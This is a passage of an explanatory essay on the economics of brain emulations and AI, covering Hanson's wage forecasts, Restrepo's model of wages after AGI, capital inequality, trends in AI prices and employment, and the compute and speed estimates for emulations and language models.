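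The human lawyers together lose $10 billion a year. Clients gain about $25 billion, of which $9 billion is savings on work they already bought and $16 billion comes from work that was too expensive before. Society is therefore $15 billion a year better off, even if the human lawyers never work again.

Hanson expected several things besides training time to slow the fall in wages. A big clan of like-minded copies might do badly at creative work. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so he thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. If training a copy was expensive, its clan might charge well above running costs to recover the investment, as software companies do. But the lowest wage that copies would accept would fall over time, as the people most willing to live on little came to supply most of the copies.

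### Living on capital

Supporting a human costs far more than running an emulation, so Hanson expected most people to stop working for money and live on what they own. Machine workers would raise the return on investment because each costs little and earns a lot. $100,000 in shares brings in $5,000 a year at a 5% return, which can't replace a salary, but $50,000 at a 50% return. A household without shares or other capital would lose its wages and have no investment income to replace them.

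Most people's largest asset is their future pay, which they cannot easily sell. Hanson therefore wanted financial institutions that would let workers trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. These workers would give up some pay in ordinary times but would still have the shares if wages collapsed. They would have to trade early, because nobody would pay much for future wages after news of a working emulation came out.

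Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them as a way to help people who had not insured themselves. A national ban would only delay emulation until some other country developed it, and by then cheaper computers would give the first emulations a bigger head start.

Taxing copies would preserve much of the gain from emulation. In the example, a tax of $8,000 a year on each copy raises the cost of a lawyer to $16,000 and halves the number of lawyers to 625,000. The tax brings in $5 billion, half of what the human lawyers lost, and clients are still $18 billion better off than before emulation. Hanson pointed out in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

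### Could the law keep wages up?

James Hughes, a bioethicist, had attacked Hanson's article in a book, and in 2006 the two argued about it by email. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) reproduces the exchange. Hughes thought that democracies could and should restrain the process with minimum wages, redistribution and limits on copying. He suggested a law that every emulation must keep at least 30% of its computing time for itself. He thought limiting copies was not unjust, because people who don't yet exist have no right to be created.

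Hanson answered with an example of how an emulation could evade a minimum wage. Suppose that the hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An emulation starting a business with 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally, but only $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, to run 10,000 copies of himself. His copies would be unlikely to report him, so inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an emulation efficiently. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

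A tenfold rise would bring a wage of $1 a year to only $10, but it would bring the lawyers' $8,000 to $80,000, most of the way back to their old salary. Hanson's reply is therefore strong only if emulations are extremely cheap. Both men accepted that firms could move to "free wage zones" unless some global authority enforced the rules.

Hughes and Hanson did not settle whom a redistributive law should help. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor. Hanson asked who the poor would be, since a clan of a million copies earning $8,000 each is very rich as a family but very poor per head. He also thought that creating lives worth living is good, so in his view something good is lost if wages are high enough to prevent most copies from existing.

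### When computing can do any job

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result without emulations. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any human job with enough computing. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing assigned to that work, and α is the amount of computing that matches one person. A person who does the work frees α units of computing for something else. If a unit of computing produces output worth A, and computers do some of the same work, the wage is

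W = A × α

For example, if the computing needed to match an accountant's work rents for $3 an hour, accountants earn $3 an hour. Wages for Hanson's copies follow nearly the same rule, since renting hardware is a large part of the cost of running them.

Wages then stop growing while computing continues to grow, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, four billion workers together perform 4 × 10^25. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a short extension of his theory, cites estimates of about 10^22 for the world's AI computing in 2025. If that capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would match the human total after seven years, and after eleven years people would earn about 1% of income.

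The calculation assumes that the AGI software exists and needs as much computing as a brain. Language-model agents may need much less. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

Comparative advantage can keep people employed without keeping their wages up. A common objection to the forecast that wages would fall is that people will keep a comparative advantage in something as long as computing is scarce. Suppose that in an hour a chip can either write code worth $100 or answer telephones as well as a person does. While chips are scarce, their owners use them for code, and people answer the telephones. As owners add chips, they run out of valuable code to write. Once another hour of code is worth only $5, owners start using chips for the telephones too, and no one will pay a person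 more than $5 an hour to answer them.

Restrepo also distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. People cannot keep any bottleneck work to themselves, because their numbers are fixed while computing power grows. They might keep supplementary work such as hospitality or live performance, but the cost of automating it would still limit their pay.

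He answers the argument that some jobs need a "human touch" by saying that enough computing could make up for its absence. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine did everything the best therapists do, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. This is convincing where the patient mainly wants to get well, but weaker where the customer is paying for human company, which no amount of computing can supply.

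### Why total wages might not fall

In Restrepo's model, total human wages never fall below their level before AGI, although some workers may earn less. Suppose 1,000 workers used to produce $60 million a year and pay $10 million for land and energy, which left them $50 million. If employers now offered them less, they could set up on their own without AGI and produce what they did before.

The argument fails if robot factories and data centres bid up the price of the land and energy these workers need. If the land and energy came to cost $40 million, the workers would have only $20 million left by working independently. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help increase the supply of both. Hanson's economy could reach the limits of land and energy within a year, so human workers there would have much less protection.

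In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that if the supplies of labour and capital stay fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Wages could therefore be good in the early stages and still collapse later.

In Restrepo's model, how fast wages fall depends on whether computers or software are scarce. If the software exists but computers are scarce, firms automate one task after another and wages adjust gradually. If computers are plentiful, workers in an occupation may earn a premium until software can do their last remaining task, and then their pay drops at once. Language models fit the second case better, because when a new model is released, there are already enough computers to run many copies of it.

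Some later work disputes how much work computers will take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that physical work may need so much computing that people keep doing it for a long time, which would preserve a positive share of income for labour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of machine work is the bottleneck and concludes that people "will indeed be missed". The software company that doubled its engineers' output supports both sides, because reviewing became a bottleneck there but the company then automated much of it.

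### Who owns the capital

If income comes from capital, who owns the capital matters much more than it does now. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that diminishing returns to capital have so far limited the advantage of the rich, since building more machines lowers the return on each and raises wages. Machines that operate themselves would remove this limit.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI firms are private, so small investors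 can't buy shares in them directly.

Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain assumed that people would own a broad mix of assets before the transition. These figures show that most Americans do not. Trammell and Patel think that with full automation, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, inequality could keep growing past 0.95.

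Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. Owners could avoid it by investing elsewhere, and fast growth would make this easier. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but at 100% it takes a year. The tax therefore needs international agreement, as Hughes's wage laws did.

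### Workers that earn no wage

Hanson's argument depends on a lawyer being willing to be copied. A language-model agent earns no wage, and its owner doesn't need its consent to copy it, so there is no minimum pay below which it would refuse to work. The owner can run another instance whenever customers will pay more than the chips and electricity cost. The price of its work depends on how hard owners compete.

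If one company had the only software able to replace the 100,000 lawyers, it could charge $99,000 a year for an instance that cost $8,000 to run. It would make a profit of about $9 billion a year, and clients would save almost nothing. Rivals would push the price down towards $8,000. Open-weight models add to the pressure, because anyone with suitable chips can run them and sell the service.

Measures of AI prices disagree, partly because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a task can cost more even when each token costs less.

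In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Their benchmarks covered science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. By comparing open-weight models with the rest, they estimated that competition accounted for some of the fall but better algorithms contributed more, lowering the price about threefold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

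*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices for about 3,200 models and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It found that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a range of 29% to 59% under other reasonable ways of handling the data. The price did not fall during the first seven months of 2026. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task. The data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task.

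| What the estimate measures | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold |
| Price of a given benchmark score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| List price per token at a given capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
| Price per completed task at a given capability (Zhu) | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |
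| Cost of running leading models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest options, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. An employer with a fixed task can switch to the cheapest adequate model, so the larger price falls are the better guide to competition with human workers. An employer who always needs the newest model may see costs rise.

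Those rising costs could still be small compared with a salary. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown. For a task that takes a person 16 hours at $100 an hour, the person would cost $1,600 and the model $48. But the model fails half the time, so someone has to check its work. If checking takes two hours per attempt and the model needs two attempts on average, the total is $496, of which $400 pays for the checking.

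### What has happened to jobs

The clearest sign that AI has affected employment is among people starting their careers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their original 2025 study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up, and that employment had changed more than pay.

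The pattern makes sense if models replace the simpler tasks that firms once gave beginners, while experienced staff assign and check the work. But the gap opened after late 2022, when rising interest rates were making investment more expensive and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. To account for this, the 2025 study compared jobs within the same firm, since a firm short of money should also cut back on jobs less exposed to AI. The comparison doesn't fully rule out these explanations, because a firm that over-hired programmers would cut programming jobs first.

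Other studies from 2025 found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their earnings and hours did not change noticeably. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption across the American labour market since the release of ChatGPT. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, and an average over all ages can hide a loss among the young. Even the 19% gap would hardly show in national totals. If the affected group held 2% of all jobs, for example, the loss would be about 0.4% of the total.

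Cheap copying and competition between model owners are the part of Hanson's mechanism that already operates, and they lower the price of work that a model can finish alone. Wages have not yet fallen to that price, because most jobs still include tasks that only people do reliably, and cheaper code or text can make those tasks more valuable. Hiring of beginners could fall for several reasons, so stronger evidence for Hanson's prediction would be a fall in experienced workers' pay in one occupation after another, soon after models learned to do the last of its tasks.

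## How fast were emulated minds expected to run?

The cost of an hour of a copy's work depends partly on how fast the copy thinks. Hanson expected a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. He also expected an hour of its thought to cost roughly the same at that speed as at human speed, because neurons are slow and operate in parallel.

### Why speed could be cheap

Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times as fast. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses this ratio to estimate the maximum speed-up for an emulation on brain-sized hardware, if signal delays are the limiting factor.

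The hardware also has to calculate what each neuron does. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 switching cycles, it would take 15 nanoseconds, making it more than a million times faster than the neuron. Hanson concluded that emulations could feasibly run at least a million times faster than brains if energy and cooling were cheap enough.

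An owner can divide an emulation's 86 billion neurons among many processors. Fast circuits would help much less if one processor had to update every neuron in turn. Doubling the number of processors halves the number of neurons each must update, so the emulation finishes a day's work in half the time. The owner rents twice the hardware for half as long, and the work costs the same. Hanson expected an emulation's hourly cost to stay roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed.

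Slowing an emulation down also saves money, but only to a point, because a slow emulation takes up as much memory as a fast one. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth using is one ten-billionth of human speed.

### Why a thousand and not a million

Sixteen emulations running at sixteen times human speed can do the work of 256 at human speed, and they need a sixteenth as much memory. If cost were the only concern, an employer should run every emulation as fast as the proportional rule allows. Hanson expects a much lower typical speed because emulations have to work with bodies and with one another.

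Hanson argues in his blog post *Fast Em Bosses* that human reaction times match the natural rhythm of small moving body parts, and that reacting faster would usually take more resources than it was worth. An emulation with a smaller body would want a faster brain, because smaller limbs swing faster. In 1994 Hanson described an emulation about 7 millimetres tall, or 1/260 of a person's height, whose body and mind ran about 260 times as fast as a person's. He assumed that a brain at ordinary speed needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of memory, and that engineers could build computers from molecule-sized mechanical parts. The emulation would use 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air, and might live underwater to keep cool. At 1,000 times human speed, the matching body is a millimetre or two tall.

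Conversation sets a tighter limit. Two people can talk comfortably in virtual reality if signals go back and forth within a reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, that is a ten-thousandth of a second of real time, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back, enough to span a large city. At a million times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 metres, enough to span a single room. Hanson put the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, and thought it might slowly fall as cities grew.

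Bostrom used much higher speeds in *Superintelligence* to illustrate what fast hardware might allow, not to predict a typical speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times as fast does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A working day at the higher speed would come to about 900 years, close to Bostrom's figure. Bostrom also writes that at 10,000 times human speed a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, but a one-metre fall would seem to take only about an hour and a quarter.

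### Life at a thousand times human speed

| Event | Time on the clock | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A light signal travels 6,000 km and back | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds |
| A program runs on one processor | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| A van crosses a city | 30 minutes | 3 weeks |
| A plane crosses an ocean | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Hanson's economy doubles | 1 month | 83 years |

The Earth would feel much bigger to a fast emulated worker, and moving anything physical would seem very slow. Hanson therefore expected factories to produce for their own neighbourhoods and hardly anyone to travel into space. Computers would also seem slow, since emulations would run on circuits about as fast as those running everyone's software, so he expected programmers to abandon most programs that must run one step at a time.

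Emulations that often talk to each other would want to run at the same speed, so Hanson expected them to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next. Cities might have separate districts for each speed, usually with the faster ones near the centre. Managers would run fast so they could coordinate more people, and speed would become a mark of class. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that with emulations crowded together like this, a few large bombs could kill the entire population.

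A typical emulation would experience two calendar years as 2,000 years, so the era would seem long to those living in it. Hanson expected minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, so several generations of workers could retire in that time. In 1994 he wrote that history would be told from the fast emulations' point of view, with little interest in how many times the Earth had turned. Growth that looks explosive from outside would seem slow to them, since they would experience one doubling as longer than most human lives.

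In Hanson's view, speed should add little to that growth because of his rule about cost. If one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 emulations at human speed and does the same work, an investor gains little by choosing the fast one.

### What one emulation would need today

A 2026 memo on whether brain emulation could make AI safer estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $40,000 an hour. The memo's author says the ideas are their own and edited the main text extensively, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the appendices, including the one that calculates the computing needed.

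The calculation starts from data that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their 2025 report. It divides each neuron into five compartments and simulates the whole brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse. With 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second, the total is 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, of which 98% are for synapses.

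Most of that work is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires one to five times a second, so no signal reaches a given synapse in more than 99.9% of steps. The software can skip the synapse until a signal arrives, then calculate how it has changed since the last one. At one signal a second, this takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000. The software still has to update the neurons at every step, which limits the overall reduction in computation to between 10-fold and 50-fold.

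| What limits the machine | H100s if every synapse is updated at every step | H100s if synapses are updated only when signals arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | No longer the main limit |
| Room in memory | 34,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 |

The right-hand column also includes long-term learning, which doubles the memory each synapse needs, so memory determines the number of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size.

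The estimate of 20,000 chips is less solid than the steps leading to it. Storing every synapse takes about 40,000 chips, and the lower figure assumes that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, perhaps half of them, without harming the mind. Nobody has tested that on a detailed brain model. The appendix also seems to count the gain from less precise arithmetic twice, since its own factors give about 10,000 chips for arithmetic, not 5,000. This doesn't change the cost, because memory still needs more chips than that, but it does affect the speed estimate.

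### Why the memo stops at five times human speed

Each of the 20,000 chips must update about 4.3 million neurons at every step, which takes at least 11 microseconds. All the chips must then exchange signals before any can begin the next step. At human speed, a step lasts 100 microseconds, so there is time to spare. At five times human speed, it lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves at most nine for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

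Five is probably optimistic. If real-time arithmetic takes 10,000 chips, as the corrected figure implies, 20,000 chips can manage only about twice human speed.

Hanson's rule holds up to around 100 times human speed, since an owner who doubles the number of chips halves the work each has to do and can run the emulation faster at a proportionally higher cost. At that speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, and adding chips cannot shorten the message's round trip.

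Hanson's estimate of a million-fold speedup assumed hardware the size of a brain. If 20,000 chips fill a hall 150 metres across, signals travel about a thousand times as far as they do in a brain. This reduces the wiring's advantage in signal travel time over the fastest nerve fibres from about a million-fold to about a thousand-fold.

However, the chips may not all need to wait for each other at every step. A signal travelling along a nerve fibre at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps, to cover 10 centimetres. Chips that simulate distant parts of the brain could therefore exchange signals less often than chips that simulate neighbouring parts.

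Existing simulations run far slower than any of these figures. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation that Lu and colleagues published in 2024, with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest rate, simulating an eight-hour working day would take about 40 days. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum, on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer, ran 578 times slower than real time.

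Lu's team used much simpler neurons than the memo does and fewer than a third as many synapses, and estimated the connections from brain scans. But their chips had only a fifth of an H100's memory, and their neurons fired at least seven times a second, which meant more signals to transmit. Getting from their slowest result to five times human speed would require a 600-fold speedup.

### What better hardware or simpler neurons could change

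At five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thought costs $8,000, which the memo compares with $200 for an hour of a senior office worker's time. If the price of computing halves every two years, the emulation will match the worker's price in about eleven years, or in about fifteen if it runs only at human speed. Hanson thought cheap emulations might take as long as a century, so their high price in 2026 is weak evidence against his forecast. However, cheaper chips do not reduce the time a signal takes to cross a data centre.

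Simulating simpler neurons would increase speed more than it would reduce cost. The kind used in the fruit fly model needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, compared with about 3,450 in the memo's model. Each chip could then update its neurons in about a tenth of a microsecond, and communication would become the main limit on speed. The number of chips would hardly change, because the synapses would still fill the memory. But neurons this simple leave out behaviour such as firing in bursts.

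Specialised hardware could give each neuron its own small processor. At two billion operations a second, each processor would finish the memo's 345 operations in 0.17 microseconds, nearly 600 times faster than real time and not far from Hanson's 1,000. That would take 86 billion processors, packed closely enough that signal delays don't slow the emulation. In the talk *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, Andregg (2023) divided the problem into memory, processors and the connections between them, and suggested that it might be easier than people assume if an emulation only has to reproduce the brain's circuits.

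The largest uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail matters. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy has a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second for matching what the brain can do, the same number Hanson assumed in 1994. About fifteen H100s can do that much arithmetic for $30 an hour, though Carlsmith warns that the computer would also need enough memory and bandwidth. His estimate is for any program that performs the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, and such a program need not copy a particular person's neurons.

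If emulations could run at only five times human speed, much of Hanson's social forecast would change. They could talk across 3,000 kilometres without an awkward delay, so they would have less reason to crowd into a few cities or sort themselves into districts by speed. They would experience an era of two calendar years as ten years, which is too short for a civilisation to rise and change. The forecasts of growth and wages would still hold at the lower speed, but not if emulations cost thousands of dollars an hour. If the memo's estimate of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 is right, all of them together could run about 2,000 emulations.

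## How fast do language models think and work?

A leading language model writes more than twenty times as fast as a person speaks, using a small fraction of the 20,000 chips that one brain emulation might need. It is harder to say how much sooner the model finishes a task than a person would, partly because people use the word "speed" for four different measurements. Reading speed is how fast a model takes in existing text, and writing speed is how fast it produces new text. Latency is the wait between a request and its answer, which testers usually time up to the first visible word. The time to finish a task also includes running programs, waiting for results and correcting mistakes.

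Language models read much faster than they write. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, an older Nvidia chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model could read at most about 22,000 tokens a second. It can write only about 145 tokens a second for a single user. At these speeds, it could read a 30,000-word contract (40,000 tokens) in about two seconds, then write a 300-word summary in nearly three.

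### One token at a time

A chip can process a whole contract at once because all the words are already there. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to choose one token before it can start on the next. For every token, the chips must also fetch the model's parameters from memory. This sets a limit on how fast one instance can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

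Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can fetch each second.

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chips must fetch 49 gigabytes per token. An H100 chip can fetch about 3.3 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, so eight of them can fetch 26.4 terabytes a second and write at most 539 tokens a second. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed a measured speed of 74 tokens a second for this model.

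Developers can raise the limit by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples it, a gain that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares to the increase in bandwidth from two generations of Nvidia chips. By the same arithmetic, a phone's slow memory limits a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters to about 19 tokens a second.

Chips often run well below the speed their memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models serving one user at a time and found that an H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the much cheaper L4 chip used 81% of its own. The H100 spent much of its time waiting for a CPU to send the next instruction.

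### Why adding chips stops helping

Splitting a model across twice as many chips can halve the time spent fetching parameters. But it less than doubles an instance's speed, because the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer (one of the stages of calculation that a token passes through).

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what this costs. In a typical design the chips combine results four times per layer, and each time takes about 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds for N chips. The time per token is therefore

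4 × layers × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes read / (N × bandwidth of one chip)

As N grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The table applies the formula to 49 gigabytes of parameters on H100s, assuming a model with 60 layers.

| Chips | Fetching parameters | Combining results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 ms | 0 | 67 |
| 8 | 1.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 366 |
| 16 | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms | 422 |
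| 64 | 0.2 ms | 3.4 ms | 278 |

Beyond about 16 chips, more hardware makes the instance slower. An emulation spread over thousands of chips has the same problem.

Two microseconds is close to the best that engineers can achieve. Epoch AI mentions a common communication method that takes at least 30 microseconds on eight H100s, however little data the chips exchange. With that method, the speed in the eight-chip example falls from 366 tokens a second to 110, which is not far above DeepSeek's measured speed.

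As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters writes half as fast. By Erdil's formula, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters can write at most 234 tokens a second on H100s, and GPT-4 at most 56 if an unofficial description of its design is right. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served the Llama model at about 150 tokens a second in 2024, so the formula gives a reasonable idea of what is possible. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth.

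*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends designing networks that deliver small messages quickly. Supercomputer networks are mostly good at moving large amounts of data instead, because engineers built them for jobs such as training. Software can also help through speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This is faster for the same reason that reading is faster than writing. Epoch AI reports that it can double the writing speed at no extra cost.

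### One fast instance or a thousand slow ones

Providers rarely run an instance as fast as they could, because doing so would waste most of the hardware. While a chip fetches parameters for one user's token, its arithmetic units are nearly idle. The chip can use the same parameters for other users' tokens before fetching the next ones, so serving many users together raises throughput, the total work done by all the instances. In the A100 example, the chip could in principle generate tokens for about 150 users at once without slowing any of them down.

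Models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token gain less at first from serving more users at once. Different tokens use different parameters, so the chips have to fetch more of the model as users join. If each token uses a random 1/s of the model, then by Erdil's formula a step that serves b users has to fetch a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, s is about 33.

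The whole model takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fills the memory of twenty H100s. The next table shows what those twenty chips could do at $2 an hour each, with 60 layers as before. It leaves out the time to send larger results between chips and to fetch the stored data on each user's earlier text, so the speeds with many users are too high.

| Users served at once | Share of model fetched | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Hardware cost per million tokens |
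|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 415 | 415 | $27 |
| 8 | 22% | 143 | 1,140 | $9.70 |
| 32 | 63% | 59 | 1,890 | $5.90 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39 | 38,600 | $0.29 |

In this example, a user pays 93 times as much per token to get tokens 11 times as fast. Hanson's rule that an hour of an emulation's thought costs about the same at any speed therefore does not apply here.

Measurements also show that sharing saves money. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which the cost fell 2.6-fold when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Erdil says that real costs range much more widely than in the simplest model, where the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest, a much smaller difference than in the table. That model assumes that every token uses all the parameters and that the network can carry any amount of data.

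### Speeds in late 2026

A few years ago, providers considered a model fast enough if it could write as fast as its user could read, which Epoch AI puts at about 10 tokens a second. An agent's intermediate steps have no reader to keep up with, so faster writing is worth more. The models in the table are at or near their highest effort setting, and the last column gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The speech figure is based on an estimate by the investment firm a16z that people can speak about 10,000 words an hour, and the typing speed is an assumption.

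| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | 1.3 | 60 | |
| Speech | 3.7 | 170 | |
| Reading | 10 | 450 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 3,600 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 3,700 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 4,400 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 161 | 7,200 | 26 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 681 | 31,000 | 18 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 75,000 | none |

The three strongest models write about 60 to 70 times as fast as the typist and eight or ten times as fast as people read. Celeris-1 writes about 450 times as fast as people speak, a little under half the thousandfold speedup of Hanson's emulation. But the fastest models on the list are far from the most capable.

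A model's speed also changes with how its owner serves it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed Astra at 54 tokens a second in early September, and by late October it was almost 50% faster.

Customers who need more speed can use specialised chips from companies such as Groq and Cerebras. These keep the model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, where the arithmetic units can fetch them much faster. This memory is small, so a provider has to spread a large model over many chips. According to mlechner's newsletter *The Economics of LLM Inference*, these chips often run the same model 5 to 10 times as fast as an H100, but at a higher price.

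### Thousands of tokens before the first word

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a model that writes quickly can still be slow to answer. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to produce its first visible word in Artificial Analysis's tests. It then wrote an answer of about 500 tokens in five seconds. If it wrote its reasoning at the same speed, the reasoning was about 62,000 tokens long. Over the whole wait, the user received an average of 35 words a minute, fewer than the typist produces.

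At its lowest setting, the same model wrote almost as fast and began answering in less than five seconds. It scored 35 on the index instead of 58, and the average benchmark task cost $0.98 instead of $10.04.

A token is therefore a poor unit of thought. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) notes that models that reason first may write orders of magnitude more tokens on the same benchmark than models that answer directly. Even among reasoning models, one that writes faster can take longer to start its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest setting and GPT-6 Astra at a middling one both score 55 on the index. Sol writes about 30% faster, but it took 277 seconds to begin its answer, while Astra took 38. On the same assumption as before, Sol wrote nearly ten times as many tokens before it answered. Sol still cost less, at $1.27 a task compared with $3.24 for Astra.

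A speed-up factor has a clear meaning for an emulation because it compares a mind with the same mind running at another speed. A person and a language model have no common unit of speed, so the best one can do is time both on the same job.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

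This is Sumner's own guess, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the Rust code is in use. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a version of Bun newer than any official release. That fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust code.

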